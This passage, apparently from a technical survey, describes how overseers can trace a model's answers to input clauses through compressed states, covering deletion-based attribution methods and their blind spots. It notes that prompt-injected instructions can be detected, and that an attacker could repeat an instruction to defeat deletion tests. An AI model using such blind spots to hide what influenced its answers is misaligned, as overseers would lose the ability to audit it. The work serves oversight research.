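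Each problem described a network of links and asked which of two things a chain of links led to. For 405 problems, the researchers could change one link so that the right answer switched from A to B. They then measured how often a model that had answered A to the original problem answered B to the edited one.

Between epochs 11 and 20, the accuracy of a small GPT-2 model that reasoned in latent states rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A version that wrote out its steps followed 72.5% of edits. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the latent model's failures, because near the end of training it was right on 97% of problems after an edit that left the answer unchanged, but on only 21% of the same problems after an edit that changed it.

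Jin and colleagues also replaced the vectors with random noise. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed 4.75% of answers early in training and none at the end. Anything a probe might have found in those vectors therefore wouldn't have explained the answers.

The pattern doesn't hold for every task. When models had to produce the answer to a math problem instead of choosing between two options, replacing the vectors changed more answers as training went on.

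As one remedy, they trained each vector to be more readable, so that the model's own output layer could predict from it the first token of the idea that the missing step had reached. At the end of training, the model followed 30% of edits, compared with 10% without this change, and its accuracy also improved.

The problem stayed in these models' context as text, so they could always reread it and answer without using the vectors. A model that has only a compressed state can't reread the input, but it can still answer from what it learned in training rather than from the state.

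## Whether an output can be traced to the relevant input through a compressed state

An overseer can check whether an answer depends on a clause by deleting the clause and rerunning the model. Context attribution extends this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. The main methods assume that the model reads the full text, and a compressed state makes the scores harder to obtain and interpret.

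### Scoring sentences by random deletion

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, developed a method that works with any language model whose output probabilities are available:

1. Split the input into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, keeping each source with probability one half. Record the result as a list $v$, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each deleted one.
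3. Give the model what remains, and record the probability $f(v)$ that it would write its original answer.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, $g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model $\hat g(v)=b+\sum_i w_i v_i$ to the results. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero:

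$$\min_{b,w}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-\hat g(v_j)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Suppose a model is given the full supply contract and outputs the answer that the buyer can't cancel in month six. The probability of this answer is 0.9 whenever clause 31 is present and 0.1 whenever it is missing. The log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2, so clause 31 gets a score of about 4.4, slightly reduced by the penalty, and the other clauses get about zero.

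Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are sources. LASSO needs far fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$, so going from 100 sources to 10,000 doubles it. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Computing the scores still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel.

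Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two tests of such scores. The top-$k$ drop measures how much the log-probability of the answer $R$ to a question $Q$ falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed from the input $C$:

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\text{ without the top }k,\,Q).$$

In the contract example, removing clause 31 gives a drop of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$. The other test, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random deletions. For each deletion, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources, then measures how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the actual probabilities. A perfect match scores 1.

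ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the simpler methods on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. Adding up attention weights worked nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. All the texts fitted within 8,192 tokens, so these results don't cover inputs long enough to need compression.

The scores measure influence, which is different from support. If a model misreads clause 4 and gives a wrong answer, clause 4 should get a high score even though it doesn't support the answer. The scores can help check an answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether its answer followed from them, its judgments were more accurate than when it was given the whole text.

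### When a clause appears twice

Suppose a schedule at the end of the contract repeats clause 31's ban on cancelling in the first year. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 if either copy is present and 0.1 if neither is. The last column gives the predictions of a linear model fitted to the log-odds, ignoring the LASSO penalty.

| Clause 31 | Schedule | Actual probability of "no" | Linear prediction |
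|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| kept | deleted | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| deleted | kept | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so each copy gets a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An overseer could wrongly conclude that the answer does not depend on the ban.

Averaging over random subsets does better. The probability is always 0.9 when clause 31 is kept and averages (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 when it is deleted, so each copy scores 0.4. (ContextCite would give each about 2.2 because it uses log-odds.) But the linear predictions are poor, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to become unreliable when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside some deletions to check the fit.

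More copies weaken the averaged scores too. With $m$ copies, deleting one matters only if all the others are already gone, which gives each copy a score of

$$\frac{0.9-0.1}{2^{m-1}}.$$

With five copies, that is 0.05. The best remedy is to delete all passages on the subject together, but this requires finding them all first.

Averaging also can't distinguish a fact stated twice from two facts that the model needs together. If the probability of "no" were 0.9 when clause 31 and the delivery date were both present, and 0.1 otherwise, each fact would again score 0.4. Single deletion separates the two cases, because it gives each duplicate 0 and each necessary fact 0.8. Using both methods is therefore more informative than using either alone.

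### Cheaper ways to estimate the scores

Single deletion takes one run for each source plus one for the full text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate its scores with three shortcuts:

- **Reusing the cache.** Everything before the deleted sentence stays the same, so the model can reuse those keys and values. This saves about half the computation without changing the scores.
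- **Starting with paragraphs.** The system deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the ones that matter most. A paragraph's score was close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97.
- **Using a smaller model.** A model of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the same family estimates how deletions would affect a 70-billion-parameter model's answer.

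Together, these shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster. The first is exact, but using a smaller model is riskier for an audit because it measures what a different model depends on. The smaller model may rely on a clause in the input whose content the larger model already learned in training.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Some attention heads consistently attend to text that influences the answer, while others attend to seemingly unrelated words, so a plain average can mislead. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and scores a source by

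$$\text{score}_i=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(i),$$

where $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to source $i$ while the model writes the answer. The coefficients come from 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. Compared with ContextCite at 32 runs per answer, AT2 pays for its training after about 2,000 answers. Its scores were about as accurate as those from many deletions, even for a model on which averaged attention did badly.

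A third line of work asks how many runs single deletion really requires. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number needn't grow with the length of the input. They gradually fade sources out, giving source $i$ a weight $w_i$ that goes from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), and treat the model's output as a smooth function of these weights:

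1. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, shows how the output responds to a slight fading of every source at once.
2. A slight fading doesn't predict a full deletion, so the algorithm also needs the higher-order terms of the Taylor series. It picks a random direction, meaning a random mix of sources to fade together, and computes how the gradient changes along it. This gives a noisy estimate for every source.
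3. It combines the estimates from several directions, leaving out extreme values.
4. It deletes the few sources with the least certain estimates and measures the effect directly.

To estimate every single deletion within an error of $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs. The result requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly; the proof needs the terms of degree $r$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/4^r$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to querying the model and its derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor.

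With the constants in the proof, an error of 0.01 and 99% reliability would take more than 100,000 runs, so deleting each source in turn would take fewer runs for nearly any document. The algorithm may need far fewer runs in practice than the proof guarantees. The only experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and 12 short passages, and Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of deleting each source alone would be zero for a clause that appears twice.

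### Where attention scores stop

When a model answers from a compressed state, the input shapes the state and the state shapes the answer. Attention weights cover only the second step. If a model reads memory vectors, these weights show which vectors it used, but not which parts of the input those vectors came from.

How well an output can be traced to the relevant input depends on the type of compressed state. In the compressor that Li and colleagues built, each vector represents a block of 4 to 16 tokens, so an overseer could trace an answer to a block. But the encoder also mixes in earlier text from the same 1,024-token window, and the influential clause may be in that earlier text instead. In a trimmed cache, the remaining entries still correspond to particular tokens but can contain information from deleted ones. A recurrent layer has no attention weights over past tokens. An overseer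 can use patching, as Yarden and colleagues did on Mamba's gates, to show that a value inside the model matters, but must still find out which clause produced it.

With a written summary, an overseer can trace the answer to a sentence in the summary, and then that sentence to the original history. AT2 does something similar when it attributes a final answer to the model's written reasoning. Without the second step, an answer can look unsupported. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model writing that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. Deleting the birth year from the source may not change the age the model gives, because the model can calculate it from what it has already written.

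Some systems use the same attention scores for compression and attribution. *RCSTAT* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses attention scores, before they are normalised, to compare how strongly the generated text matches the prompt with how strongly it matches itself. It uses the results to evict cache entries and to trace outputs, and reports improvements on both tasks. Using one measure for both is efficient, but I think it would be a poor way to audit the compression. If clause 31 scores too low, the system could evict it, and the trace would also rank it as unimportant.

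### Deleting a source, compressing again and answering again

An overseer can avoid these problems by treating the compressor and the model as a single system:

1. Compress the original input $C$, ask the question $Q$, and record the answer $R$ and its probability.
2. Delete a source from the original and compress what remains from scratch.
3. Ask the same question, and record the new probability of $R$.
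4. Repeat for other sources, or for random subsets.

ContextCite needs only one change for this, which is to measure the probability after compression. If $E$ is the compressor and $C_v$ is the text that remains,

$$f(v)=p\big(R\mid E(C_v),\,Q\big).$$

The test compares only inputs and outputs, so it is valid whatever happens inside the system. It applies equally to recurrent states, memory vectors and summaries. A verbal decoder could suggest which clauses to test first.

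Testing by deletion requires the original text and a new compression for every deletion. If the 40,000-token contract has 60 clauses, deleting each in turn means reading about 2.4 million tokens. A recurrent model could avoid about half of that by saving its state before each clause and restarting from there, much as Liu and colleagues reuse the cache. Other compressors are far slower. With the search that Kuratov and colleagues used, 32 deletions from a long text could take 5 to 11 hours on one GPU. That search also finds different vectors for the same text, which would add noise to the comparison.

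Written summaries are noisy too, because a model can write a different one each time. Suppose clause 31 is kept in a quarter of summaries, and the model answers "no" 90% of the time when the summary includes it and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Over many summaries, the model answers "no" 30% of the time when the clause is in the original and 10% of the time when the clause is deleted. An overseer would need about 30 summaries of each version for this difference to reach two standard errors. The comparison only measures the clause's average effect, so to find out whether a particular answer depended on clause 31, the overseer also has to check the summary the model used for that answer.

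### Deletion frees room for something else

Because the system's budget is limited, a deletion can also change what else it keeps. This is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose an eviction method keeps 4,000 of the contract's 40,000 tokens, including all 100 tokens of clause 31. If the overseer deletes the clause, the system can keep 100 other tokens in its place. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the missing clause or the tokens that replaced it.

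With eviction, the overseer can separate the two effects by rerunning the shortened contract and forcing the system to keep only the other 3,900 tokens it kept before. Any remaining change in the answer then comes from losing the clause, not from newly kept tokens. With compressors that turn each block of text into a vector, the overseer can keep the blocks aligned by replacing the clause with neutral text of the same length. Recurrent states and summaries have no such simple control.

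In a recurrent state, irrelevant text can affect an answer. In the earlier example of linear attention, the layer returned 6.2 instead of 5 for one key because another pair with a similar key contributed to the result. Deleting that other pair would restore the 5, so the test would correctly find that the output depended on it, even though it had nothing to do with the question.

Deleting half the text at a time, as ContextCite does, makes the problem worse. If a state holds only 30 of the contract's 60 clauses and clause 31 ranks fortieth in importance, the system drops it, and the model wrongly answers "yes", the buyer can cancel. Random deletion leaves only about 20 of the 39 higher-ranked clauses, so clause 31 nearly always fits unless it was deleted too. When it fits, the model answers "no", so clause 31 gets a large negative score for the original "yes".

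That score is wrong about the original answer, which was the same with or without clause 31 in the contract. It would still be a useful warning that the clause matters to the question. The overseer should delete only a few clauses at a time to get an accurate trace, although this takes more runs.

### Answers the model already knew

A model's weights can hold the same information as a clause, and deleting the clause from the input doesn't remove it from the weights. If the model has learned that supply contracts usually bind the buyer for a year, it may assign "no" a probability of 0.9 whether or not clause 31 is present. Single deletion then gives the clause a score of zero. Averaging over subsets doesn't help, because the weights stay the same whichever clauses are deleted.

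In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how prior knowledge affects attribution scores. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection they used to fine-tune the models, and three came from text they held out. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other attribution methods to three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning.

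The methods ranked the passages quite differently after fine-tuning. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and the top places count most, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so some rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance. Prior knowledge may not be the only reason for the differences. If several passages barely affect an answer, their order is mostly noise, and fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways.

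Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training collection. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. The methods weren't designed for this, and the researchers had to add rules to turn scores into labels. But the result shows why a low score is ambiguous: it can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

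The usual tests can't detect this problem, because they also work by removing text. If removing clause 31 doesn't change the answer, a score of zero for that clause perfectly predicts the result. Trinh and colleagues consider such scores unfaithful because the passage supports the answer. I think zero is correct for tracing causes, since the model would have given the same answer without the clause. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the contract contains no such ban.

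As with the planted details described earlier, an overseer can learn more by changing the clause than by deleting it. If they change the ban to 23 weeks, compress the contract again and get the answer "23 weeks", the detail must have passed through the state. This still leaves some doubt about the original answer, because a model might use the text when a term is unusual but rely on its training when the term is ordinary.

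### What the tests can support

An overseer might want to establish that an answer depends on a certain passage, that it depends on nothing improper, or that the compression lost nothing relevant. Deletion tests are best at showing the first. If removing clause 31 reliably changes the answer from "no" to "yes", and the overseer has ruled out the possibility that the deletion just made room for other text in the compressed state, the answer depended on the clause. If the answer stays the same, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't depend on the clause, because the contract may repeat the clause elsewhere or the model may already know the rule.

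The tests can find some improper influences, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source 90 times. In two small sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 85% and 90% of cases. It can also find unexpected causes. In one attack, researchers planted text to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article. ContextCite instead attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the planted text.

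But no number of such tests can show that nothing improper influenced an answer. An attacker could repeat an instruction so that deleting one copy has no effect, and a bias the model learned in training isn't in the input. An overseer can rule out a particular influence with more confidence by deleting every mention of it. For example, they could remove all references to a supplier's nationality and check whether the model's assessment of the contract changes.

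A deletion test can't show by itself that the compression lost nothing relevant. If the state has dropped clause 31, deleting the clause from the original will usually change nothing, just as if it had been irrelevant. The overseer can separate these cases by making the same deletion for a model that reads the full text, and measuring the probability of the same answer in both systems:

| Effect of deletion with the full text | Effect through the compressed state | Likely explanation |
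|---|---|---|
| large | large | both systems use the passage |
| large | small | compression lost the passage, or the model ignored it |
| small | large | interference, or room freed for other text |
| small | small | the passage is irrelevant, repeated or already known |

In the contract example, deleting clause 31 would lower the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.1 for the model with the full text, but might leave it at 0.1 for the model with the compressed state. The overseer would then know that clause 31 had not affected the second model's answer. This comparison covers only the questions the overseer asks, and it requires a model to read the whole contract, which compression was meant to avoid. It is therefore more practical for testing a compressor on sample documents than for checking every answer.

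### What an outsider can do with an opaque state

A customer who has saved a conversation can run the deletion test on OpenAI's encrypted compaction item without decrypting it. The customer deletes a message from the saved history, requests a new compaction and asks the question again.

If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the customer has to estimate them by asking repeatedly. Five answers from each version are usually enough to tell 90% from 10%, but telling 50% from 40% takes about 200 from each. If the summaries vary, the customer should request a new one for each answer.

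Conversations are also harder to edit cleanly than contracts, because later messages often repeat earlier ones. If a user says not to contact the supplier before Friday, the model may reply that it will wait until Friday. Deleting the user's message leaves the model's copy, so the instruction could get a score of zero even though the model is following it. The customer would have to remove the reply and any later mention too. If the provider has encrypted the model's earlier reasoning, the customer can't check it for copies, but may be able to omit it entirely.

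Someone who has only the encrypted item can leave it out and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the answer depends on the item as a whole. They can't trace the answer to a particular message without the original conversation. The provider could keep that conversation and let an independent auditor run the deletions, but this wouldn't work for conclusions that a model had stored only as vectors.
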